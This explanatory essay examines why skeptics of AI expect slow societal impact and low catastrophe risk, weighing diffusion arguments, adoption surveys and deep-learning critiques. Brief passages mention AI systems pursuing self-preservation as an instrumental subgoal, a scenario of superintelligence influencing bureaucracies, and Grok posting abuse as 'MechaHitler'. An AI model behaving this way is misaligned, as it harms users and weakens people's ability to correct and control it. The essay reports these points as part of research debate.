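# AI as normal technology, doubts about deep learning, and why both go with long timelines and low risk estimates

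## What are the two skeptical views, and how could one worldview shape two forecasts?

People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree mainly about when AI will transform the economy and society, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Those who expect the transformation late usually rate catastrophe as unlikely, and many of those who expect it within a few years are afraid of it. The two questions seem separate, since a technology could arrive soon and do little harm, or arrive in a century and be catastrophic.

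*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate in April and May 2023 between 11 people who worried about AI and 11 who mostly didn't. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic gave 0.12%. The organizers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

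The organizers chose these 22 people because they disagreed about risk, so the numbers illustrate the pattern but don't measure how common it is. It may be weaker in other groups. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, used a survey of machine-learning researchers to check whether those who gave a higher chance of human-level AI within ten years also gave a higher chance that people lose control of it and die out. The two estimates didn't look correlated, though this was only a spot check.

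### Two kinds of skeptic

Two rather different groups expect AI's transformation late and play down the danger. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor speak for one of them. In April 2025 they set out what they call a worldview in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. (A worldview, as the word is used here, is a set of background assumptions through which a person reads evidence and from which several forecasts follow at once.) By "AI is normal technology" they mean three things:

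- a description of current AI as a tool, and not as something like a separate species;
- a prediction that in the foreseeable future AI will change society over decades, with people and organizations still in control;
- a prescription that people should treat AI as a tool they can and should control, which in the authors' view takes neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

A reader could accept only part of this, for example by agreeing that today's chatbots are tools but expecting their successors to be something else.

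The word "normal" has caused a lot of confusion. Electricity and the internet are normal technologies in this sense, so the label doesn't mean small. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say they are not AI skeptics, and Narayanan said so again in a 2026 interview with Persuasion. Their original essay contains no probabilities, and in a 2024 essay that AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* lists among their main ones, they call estimates of the probability of catastrophe too unreliable to inform policy. Other people count them among those who think the risk is low because they argue that people can keep AI under control, not because they have given a low probability of catastrophe.

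The other group doubts deep learning, a way of making software by training it instead of writing out its rules. Engineers connect many layers of simple computing units into a neural network, feed it many examples, and use an algorithm to adjust the strength of the connections so that the outputs improve. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

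Skeptics of deep learning think its methods, especially large language models, won't reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) without new ideas. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is probably the best-known critic. Yann LeCun is a more surprising one, since he shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for helping create deep learning. He doubts language models more than neural networks in general.

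Other AI experts share these doubts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. But Field told them that AGI meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, which is much more demanding than matching people at most cognitive work.

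Some of these critics dismiss the danger because they doubt the method. When Field asked respondents for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Field reports LeCun's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe as effectively zero. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance at 99%.

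Estimates like these are nicknamed P(doom), and they are personal judgments. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard way to calculate them, and people disagree about whether doom means extinction, the permanent loss of human power, or the collapse of civilization.

### What "long timelines" means

A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will be able to do something, while an impact timeline is a forecast of when that ability will transform the economy and society. People often call both "timelines", but the two groups of skeptics mean different ones.

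A deep-learning skeptic has a long capability timeline and therefore a long impact timeline. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a long impact timeline, but they would keep it even if capabilities advanced quickly, because diffusion is slow. Diffusion is the social process by which use of a technology spreads and organizations, laws and habits adapt to it.

Rapid progress therefore affects the two views differently. Interest in the normal-technology view surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor said they found this strange, and that people shouldn't agree with them because of a weak model or disagree because of a breakthrough the next day. A breakthrough would be a bigger problem for Marcus, at least if it came from the methods he doubts, because each difficult task a language model masters makes it harder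 to argue that the approach is nearing its limits.

Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that improves the next.

The 2023 forecasts show why the timelines should be kept separate. The skeptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues recruited gave a median 90% chance of "powerful AI" by 2100, defined as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The worried group's median was 88%. Yet the skeptics expected AI to take over as the main force in the world around 2450, about four hundred years later than the worried group did. Part of this gap may come from the question's very high bar, which required AI's lead in power over people to be at least as large as people's lead over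 other animals in 2023. The organizers say that the gap between the skeptics' two answers needs more research.

The field's terms make this distinction easy to miss. A date for AGI is a capability timeline, since AGI is defined by what a system can do. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses the common definition, which is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Someone could consistently expect AGI in 2035 and transformative AI in 2070.

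Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. McAleese borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Most extinction scenarios involve such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor call the idea incoherent as people usually frame it, and this matters a great deal to their views on speed and safety.

The size of the change is a separate question from its speed. In the Persuasion interview, the political scientist Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that they agreed about the speed but perhaps not about the scale. Narayanan replied that many of his critics are in the same position. They might accept that the change will take decades but still expect a far bigger eventual transformation than he does.

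### Three possible links between the forecasts

Suppose a homeowner believes her builder is slow and careful. She predicts that her extension will be finished late and that its roof won't leak. Her view of the builder is a common cause of both predictions, which means it influences both and makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

A shared worldview could explain why skeptics forecast both long timelines and low risk. Many of the 2023 skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. If so, AI will take a long time to remake society, and the rapid extinction of humanity is unlikely too. The worried participants observed that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and concluded that our prospects are grim once AI is much more capable than we are. That premise supports a high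 risk estimate but doesn't imply that the danger will come soon, so something else must explain why they also expect AI to take over soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe worldviews in much the same way, as a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary, readings of the evidence and predictions that reinforce each other. But they also say that once a reader accepts a few basic premises, such as the one about superintelligence, their case for slow economic effects and their case for safety rest largely on different arguments, and that a person can coherently accept one case and not the other. So it isn't obvious how closely the parts of a worldview are connected.

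The two forecasts might also go together for a worse reason than a shared worldview. Heninger suspected that some people first decide how doomed humanity is and then answer every other question to match. He listed nine questions whose answers should be at least partly independent, including how far off AGI is, how hard it is to teach an AI good values, and how hard it is to govern AI research. He had the impression that many people's answers are correlated anyway, but admitted that he had no good evidence for this.

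Field found that beliefs about AI cluster. Experts who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that others overstate the risk. But Field asked when respondents wanted AGI to be built, not when they expected it, so the survey doesn't show whether these beliefs go with long timelines. The experts who saw AI as a tool wanted AGI sooner, but they could still have expected it late.

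**Late arrival itself** could lower the risk, because it leaves more time for preparation and especially for alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On those guesses, the risk would be 40% for a superintelligence that arrives in 2032 and 10% for one that arrives in 2062. He calls the figures very uncertain.

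He also points out that an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. Natural dangers, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, add little risk, about 1 in 10,000 per century in total. McAleese worries more about new technologies such as synthetic biology.

Many skeptics have used a looser version of the argument. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023) collects claims that superintelligence is centuries away and that people have plenty of time to prepare. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who wrote it, oppose these claims and fairly point out that the safety work might take even longer than the AI. Extra time also helps only if people use it, and those who think the problem is too distant to work on may not.

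Long timelines lower risk estimates partly because most of those estimates have a deadline, and an AI system that doesn't exist by 2100 can't cause a catastrophe by then. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, the two groups were much closer, at 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the worried group. That question covered a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the human population and very low well-being, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with 0.12% and 20%. Still, a fair amount of the disagreement seems to have been about when things would go wrong.

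The remaining possible explanation is **social influence**. People pick up beliefs from colleagues, conferences and reading lists, and they may get a timeline and a risk estimate from the same source without ever connecting the two. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that something surprising had happened than simply conform.

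Field's survey offers weak evidence of the same thing. In it, 63% of the experts had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is a central idea in AI safety: AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Respondents who were more familiar with the idea tended to be less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field suggests that unfamiliarity leads to skepticism, but it could as easily be that people who are already worried about AI read more about its risks.

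All three links could operate at once, but they have different implications for a forecaster who changes her mind about dates. If delay itself lowers the risk, a forecaster who moves AGI from 2070 to 2035 should raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the two forecasts share a common cause, she should raise it only if her reason for moving the date also bears on risk. Similarly, a homeowner whose house is ahead of schedule has new reason to worry about the roof if the builder has been cutting corners, but not if the bricks simply came early. If the link is mostly social, both forecasts may shift when a researcher changes jobs, even without any news about AI.

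## Why would powerful AI change the world slowly?

After a laboratory builds a capable model, somebody has to turn it into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations have to rearrange their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, even if models improve very quickly, which is why their timeline for AI's impact is long.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

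"AI as Normal Technology," the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, divides the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of that use and society's adjustment to it. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan listed a way to measure each stage and the obstacles that slow it.

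| Stage | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models | Researchers herd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Uplift studies, which test how much a product helps its users | Models can do a task but not reliably; products improve through use |
| Adoption | Surveys of users | Learning curves; worries about safety |
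| Diffusion | Economic indicators | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

A measure of one stage can mislead people about another. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of test-takers on the bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and lawyers spend much of their time on work that is harder to grade, such as preparing a filing when reasonable colleagues would disagree about strategy. Higher exam scores since then don't answer the objection that exams measure the wrong thing.

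Reliability is a separate problem from capability. An app that delivers the right meal 80% of the time can deliver meals, but few people would keep using it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the methods for making a product reliable often differ from one application to the next, so a better general-purpose model doesn't make every product reliable at once.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier helped compile a list of about 50 applications that predict what individuals will do and help make decisions about them, such as how likely a defendant is to reoffend or whether a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression, which combines a fairly small number of weighted factors. None used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

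A tool from Epic, which makes software for hospitals, illustrates one reason for the caution. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. The model relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe them when they suspect sepsis, so a prescription is an excellent clue in old patient records but useless as an early warning to a doctor who already suspects it.

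Regulators often enforce this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do the same when AI reaches new high-stakes areas. They give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices suddenly plunged, probably in part because of automated trading. The crash led to new curbs on trading. But they take seriously the worry that rules for high-risk AI could turn into runaway bureaucracy, and they want governments to help useful AI spread.

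The list of 50 applications is good evidence about courts, insurers and welfare agencies, but much weaker evidence about offices where mistakes do little harm. For ordinary businesses, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on history, especially the economic historian Paul David's work on electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electrification barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their entire factory layouts around production lines. They also had to hire and train people differently, and each industry learned by experiment what worked.

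Steam power was also slow to raise productivity. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains came only after 1830. The industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much.

Sometimes institutions, rather than users, hold a technology back. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the consequences of not modernizing it have become obvious. Controllers can't fix this by learning new software. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that reforming a rigid institution is much more uncertain than changing users' habits, which happens slowly but predictably.

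### Slow adoption also slows innovation

The four stages overlap. Developers trained the first chatbots on text that already existed, but much of what people know about their jobs isn't written down. An AI system, or the company that makes it, has to learn this by doing the work. So a product often needs users before it becomes good enough to attract more, and slow adoption makes it improve more slowly.

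Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars, which they compare with AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself and became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, and this produced better data for improving the software. But the process took more than two decades. AlphaZero could lose any number of games without hurting anyone, but mistakes on the road can injure people, so developers could expand their road tests only a little at a time.

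This loop may have to run separately in every industry, and for complex tasks in every organization, partly because firms don't like sharing sensitive data with AI companies. It can be even slower in science, because finding out whether a drug or an economic policy works usually takes experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

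The best-known reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon become superintelligent. They point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. They think self-driving cars took longer because current AI learns so little from each example, and they see no reason why future AI should stay that inefficient. A more efficient learner might also learn a lot from the few hundred million conversations that people have with ChatGPT each day, including how societies work.

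This is a good objection to any fixed limit on how fast machines can learn, but the machines would still need testing. A state can license a teenager after a short exam because it has long experience with teenage drivers, and it has no such experience with a new kind of machine. Even if a car learned to drive in an afternoon, it would have to cover many miles before anyone knew how often it caused fatal crashes.

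More generally, Narayanan and Kapoor think better models won't remove the speed limits, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system. A model that improves its own design still needs approval from regulators, and hospitals still have to change their staffing to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to affect the world slowly even if recursive self-improvement made AI methods advance extremely fast.

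They also find that the parts of a job that AI speeds up usually aren't the bottlenecks. Earlier software has already captured many of the available gains, and the remaining bottlenecks persist because of regulation or other outside constraints. In competitive fields such as law, people may use the time they save to outdo each other. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many pages, the case won't necessarily end sooner.

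In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of deep learning, thought it obvious that AI would beat radiologists within five years, and said people should stop training new ones. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan says this growth doesn't seem to be due to any skill at which radiologists are known to outperform AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

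All this assumes that AI remains something people have to fit into an organization. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the opposite view, that highly capable systems might adapt to each workplace, learn on the job and solve the problems of their own deployment. A hospital doesn't redesign its wards when it hires a doctor. If an AI system could join the staff in the same way, there would be much less delay from learning curves and unreliable products, and less of the reorganization that electricity required. Laws and licensing requirements would still apply, as they do to a new doctor.

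Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely skeptical that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) will become such "drop-in replacements" for workers. This disagreement probably matters more than the history of electricity, because AI that could replace workers could also help plan the workplace changes needed to use it, which electric motors could not do for factories.

### Whose adoption matters?

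The AI Futures Project also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the wrong adopters. Courts and hospitals are unusually cautious, and the group expects the most aggressive users to determine how fast AI is adopted. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In 2025, after an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it to check facts.

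Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention comparable failures. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected people to chat with it for so long. They stress that little was at stake. Still, companies released these products without finding faults that seem obvious in hindsight, so safety concerns don't slow every company down.

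Individuals can also adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. To buy a sepsis tool, a hospital would hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire experts to install it and send its doctors for training, but a doctor who wants ChatGPT's opinion of a treatment plan can type in the plan and ask. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group thinks language models spread this way because the models are so general, and in some respects so much like people, that a lawyer can consult one much as she would a paralegal.

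More recent evidence partly supports the claim about individuals. In a survey of small-business workers by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling firm Ipsos, half said they used AI at work. As MHL News reported in *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 19% said that employees exploring on their own had mostly driven adoption at their workplace, while 11% credited guidance from the organization.

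But email and smartphones entered the workplace in much the same way, so this doesn't make AI abnormal. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel (2026) describes the usual pattern. A few early adopters show others what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to explain. He finds the adoption of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, so ordinary that it's boring.

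The AI Futures Project makes a stronger argument, based on a scenario in which the most important adopters are the AI laboratories, the government and the military rather than ordinary workers. Laboratories face few regulations, know the technology better than anyone and can use a new model the day it's ready. If they use it to speed up their own research, AI could become far more capable while most firms are still working out how to use the previous version. The group thinks a superintelligent system could then help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

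They have less evidence for the other two. They cite a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in Defense Department contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The contracts show that the military plans to use AI for something, as the group itself puts it, but they don't show how much the military has changed.

### Deployment is not diffusion

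Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of these numbers measure the wrong thing. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

They are especially unimpressed by a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. Social networks grow slowly at first because they're no use until your friends join, and Netflix charged a subscription. A year later ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million. It has grown a great deal since, but they object that a weekly user count still counts someone who asks for one recipe the same as a programmer who uses it all week.

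The two sides' figures for doctors depend heavily on what each survey asked. Narayanan and Kapoor counter the 76% figure for using ChatGPT in clinical decisions with a survey by the American Medical Association. Most doctors in that survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment.

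Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI feels different from earlier technologies, and they no longer attribute this mainly to a cognitive bias. In the 1990s people had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper and connections faster. Now a new feature reaches everyone at once, and each person has to decide straight away whether to use it. They think instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster but makes it feel dramatically faster.

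### How fast is AI spreading?

The best-known early figures date from August 2024, when about 40% of US adults used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers had reached only 20% within three years. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and the estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor added that computers were expensive and a chatbot costs little or nothing, so by some measures AI may have spread more slowly than computers did.

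Anthropic (2025) called the speed of AI adoption unprecedented, though it makes the Claude models and benefits if people think adoption is fast. It reported that 40% of US employees used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that AI took two years to reach adoption levels that the internet reached in about five. At an elite college studied in *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), adoption reached 80% within two years of ChatGPT's release. The researchers suggest this was because students already had the devices and could use AI for free. Students can also change how they write an essay without consulting anyone, so a college is a poor guide to how quickly a bank will change.

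By late 2025, growth in the use of AI at work seemed to have stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cites a tracker in which the share of working-age Americans who used generative AI at work every day was 12.1% in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later. In another survey, use at work fell from 46% to 37% between June and September 2025. The share of firms that told the US Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks, weighted by number of employees, had slipped to 11%.

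Economists disagree about how much the Census figure shows, according to Mint. Critics think the question is too narrow because it asks only about AI used in producing goods and services, and they suspect that employees would report more use than their managers do. Defenders of the figure reply that only the government can survey a representative range of firms. A firm that answers yes may use AI for one small task or depend on it throughout.

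Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. As @IT reported in *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 69% of the firms used some form of AI. In the United States 78% did, compared with the Census-based figure of 11% for November 2025. A gap that large must come mostly from differences in who answered and what counted as AI, so the share of firms "using AI" can't settle the dispute about speed.

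Measures of how deeply people use AI are more useful, and most are low. The executives in the same survey used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% never used it. In a Goldman Sachs survey in August 2026, 86% of small businesses used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) notes that all the respondents were alumni of a Goldman Sachs training program, so they aren't typical. In the Chamber of Commerce poll, 6% of the small-business workers who used AI said they used it to automate work with minimal human involvement.

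Some of these measures are rising quickly, though. Executives' average use grew by about half in less than a year. Among AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey, the share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, and the share using it for data analysis rose from 26% to 42%.

The effects on output look even smaller. In *Firm Data on AI*, 89% of firms reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and 60% expected none over the next three.

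Small effects today don't rule out large ones soon. In what economists call a productivity J-curve, firms spend time and money reorganizing before they see the benefits, so measured productivity stays flat or dips before it climbs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that the data fit either the early part of such a curve or genuinely slow integration. Those who expect AI to spread quickly can also point out that electricity went through the same lull, and that people have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity.

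The data favor Narayanan and Kapoor on the narrower question of whether deployment is diffusion, since AI use is broad but mostly shallow. But these data hardly bear on the AI Futures Project's claim about laboratories. A survey of firms gives an AI laboratory the same weight as a bakery, so the averages would look much the same whether or not AI research was about to accelerate.

### What slow diffusion implies about AGI

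Slow diffusion lengthens the impact timeline but doesn't by itself lengthen the capability timeline. A company could have AGI while most insurers were still testing an earlier model in pilot projects. In a May 2025 newsletter essay, Narayanan and Kapoor said that they expect AI capabilities to keep increasing, and that even AGI wouldn't shock the economy because it would take decades to spread.

They argued that a lead of a few months in AI models means little in the rivalry between the United States and China if the benefits take decades to arrive. They estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind. In their view, what matters is how effectively each country uses AI, and they thought China was held back by having less cloud computing, digitization and workforce training. But a few months could matter enormously if the AI Futures Project is right about laboratories.

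Slow diffusion could delay AGI itself, because developers improve AI partly by learning from how it is used. They can train a model to write code or prove theorems without deploying it in a workplace, since a computer can check the answers. If most cognitive work is like that, or if AI becomes much better at learning from a few examples, laboratories may not need to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. But AI would have to spread widely before it could match people at most jobs if much of that work depends on unwritten knowledge inside organizations.

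Whether slow diffusion delays AGI also depends on how AGI is defined. In 2018 OpenAI defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor object that this describes the state of the world more than a property of an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. Slow diffusion delays AGI almost automatically under this definition, but needn't delay it at all under one based on test results.

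It could also make AGI hard to recognize. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some people thought it was AGI and others saw only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the two groups had different jobs in mind, because the gap between a general ability and a useful product varies so much from field to field. If the only convincing test is years of real work in many industries, a company could build AGI long before experts agreed that it had.

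A reader could accept the whole argument about diffusion and still expect AGI before 2030, with most people's jobs changing much later. Some effects could come sooner because, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2026, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt anything.

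## Why do critics of deep learning expect general intelligence to arrive late?

Slow diffusion is compatible with AGI arriving early or late, but critics of deep learning expect it to arrive late. They argue that present methods won't produce general intelligence, and they assume that the missing ideas will take a long time to find. They have written a great deal about the first claim and much less about the second.

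Besides Marcus and LeCun, François Chollet and Melanie Mitchell are especially influential critics. Chollet is a software engineer who designed the ARC-AGI tests and co-founded the ARC Prize, the organization that runs them. Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. The critics disagree on a remedy. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with rule-based programming, while LeCun wants a different kind of neural network.

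### Following a rule beyond the examples

Marcus's main complaint is that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples but can fail absurdly on cases that don't. A network's training distribution is the range of cases it learned from. In the late 1990s, Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers, which are strings of 0s and 1s, but he showed it only even ones, which always end in 0. When he then gave it an odd number such as 1111, it answered 1110. A person would have guessed the rule "repeat what you see", but the network had learned what to do with each digit separately, and none of its training examples had ended in 1.

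An ordinary computer program copies odd numbers without trouble because it uses a variable. The instruction "print x" works for any x, including values the programmer never thought of. Marcus calls this kind of operation symbol manipulation and thinks general intelligence needs it.

*The probability that artificial general intelligence will be ...*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a similar example from logic. Any sentence of the form "if A and B, then A" is true, whatever A and B are. The essay tests GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on a sentence of this form, with "the moon is made of green cheese" as A and "cows chew cud" as B. GPT-3 answered that the sentence was not true. It seemed to react to the fact that the moon isn't made of cheese.

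A model that solves research-level mathematics is unlikely to fail on the same sentence, but Marcus expects new failures after developers fix the old ones, because more training data widens the range of cases a network has seen but still leaves some outside it. According to Daily Planet's account of the argument, a June 2025 paper by Apple researchers showed that even "reasoning" models have this problem. The researchers tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, and accuracy collapsed as the puzzles grew. Critics of the paper replied that the models were running out of room for their answers, since a ten-disk tower takes at least 1,023 moves and the models had to write out every one.

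A bigger difficulty for Marcus is how wide the training distribution has become. If nearly everything an office worker does resembles something in the training data, an AI system could fail on truly new problems and still match people at most cognitive work. So his argument supports a late date for AGI only if ordinary work is full of new situations, or if the rare failures are serious enough to outweigh the value of the rest of the work.

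### Predicting text without knowing the world

LeCun thinks language models learn a lot about text but very little about the world it describes. In his view, they lack a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he explained that a system with a world model can plan by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the one that brings it closest to its goal. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) gives the example of travelling from his New York office to Paris. The traveller has to get to the airport, which means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street, and he can plan each of these steps at its own level of detail.

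LeCun argues that more text won't supply this understanding because most of what people and animals know was never in words. He compares a language model with a four-year-old child. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes per second, so she has taken in roughly 1.1 × 10^15 bytes. A language model of the time had trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read, but the child has received about fifty times more data.

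Counting bytes exaggerates the difference. A film of an empty room contains many bytes but little information, because each frame repeats the one before. Children blind from birth also develop general intelligence without any visual data. The comparison supports the claim that text isn't the only source to learn from more strongly than the claim that text can't be enough.

LeCun argues that developers can't simply apply the same method to video. A language has a limited stock of words, so a model can assign a probability to each possible next word. Video has far too many possible next frames for that, and most of the differences between them don't matter. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, puts it as "Pixels are not state". His alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA),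 a neural network that turns what it observes into a compressed description and predicts the next description instead of the next image. This description can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

LeCun's list of what language models can't do has become shorter. His 2024 slides included reasoning, planning, mathematics and using tools such as calculators among the things they weren't good for. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but that most information in the real world is much harder to predict (凤凰网, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

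LeCun's case was much weaker on mathematics by then, but he still had evidence from the physical world. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as calling language models "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as industrial video. He also notes that there are still no household robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. How much this delays AGI depends on how it is defined. An AI system that can't clear a dinner table could still meet a definition that requires matching people at most cognitive work, but not one that requires replacing most workers in physical jobs such as plumbing.

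### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known argument is mathematical. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token depends on the ones already written. LeCun supposes that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens contains no error is

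P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If a model makes one mistake per 1,000 tokens (e = 0.001), it gets each token right with probability 0.999 and 1,000 in a row right with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Longer answers are much less likely to be free of mistakes, as the first row of this table shows.

| Error rate per token | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
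| 0.0001 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 95% | 90% |

LeCun concluded that language models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. But in the other rows, a model with a tenth of the error rate can write an answer ten times as long with the same reliability. By this formula, reliable answers can keep getting longer as long as error rates keep falling, and the tasks that models can finish have been getting longer.

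Independence of errors is also a strong assumption, as LeCun himself said in a 2024 interview discussed in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) provides evidence against it. Models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately when the earlier digits were correct than when they were wrong, even though the last digit didn't depend on them, so one mistake made the next more likely.

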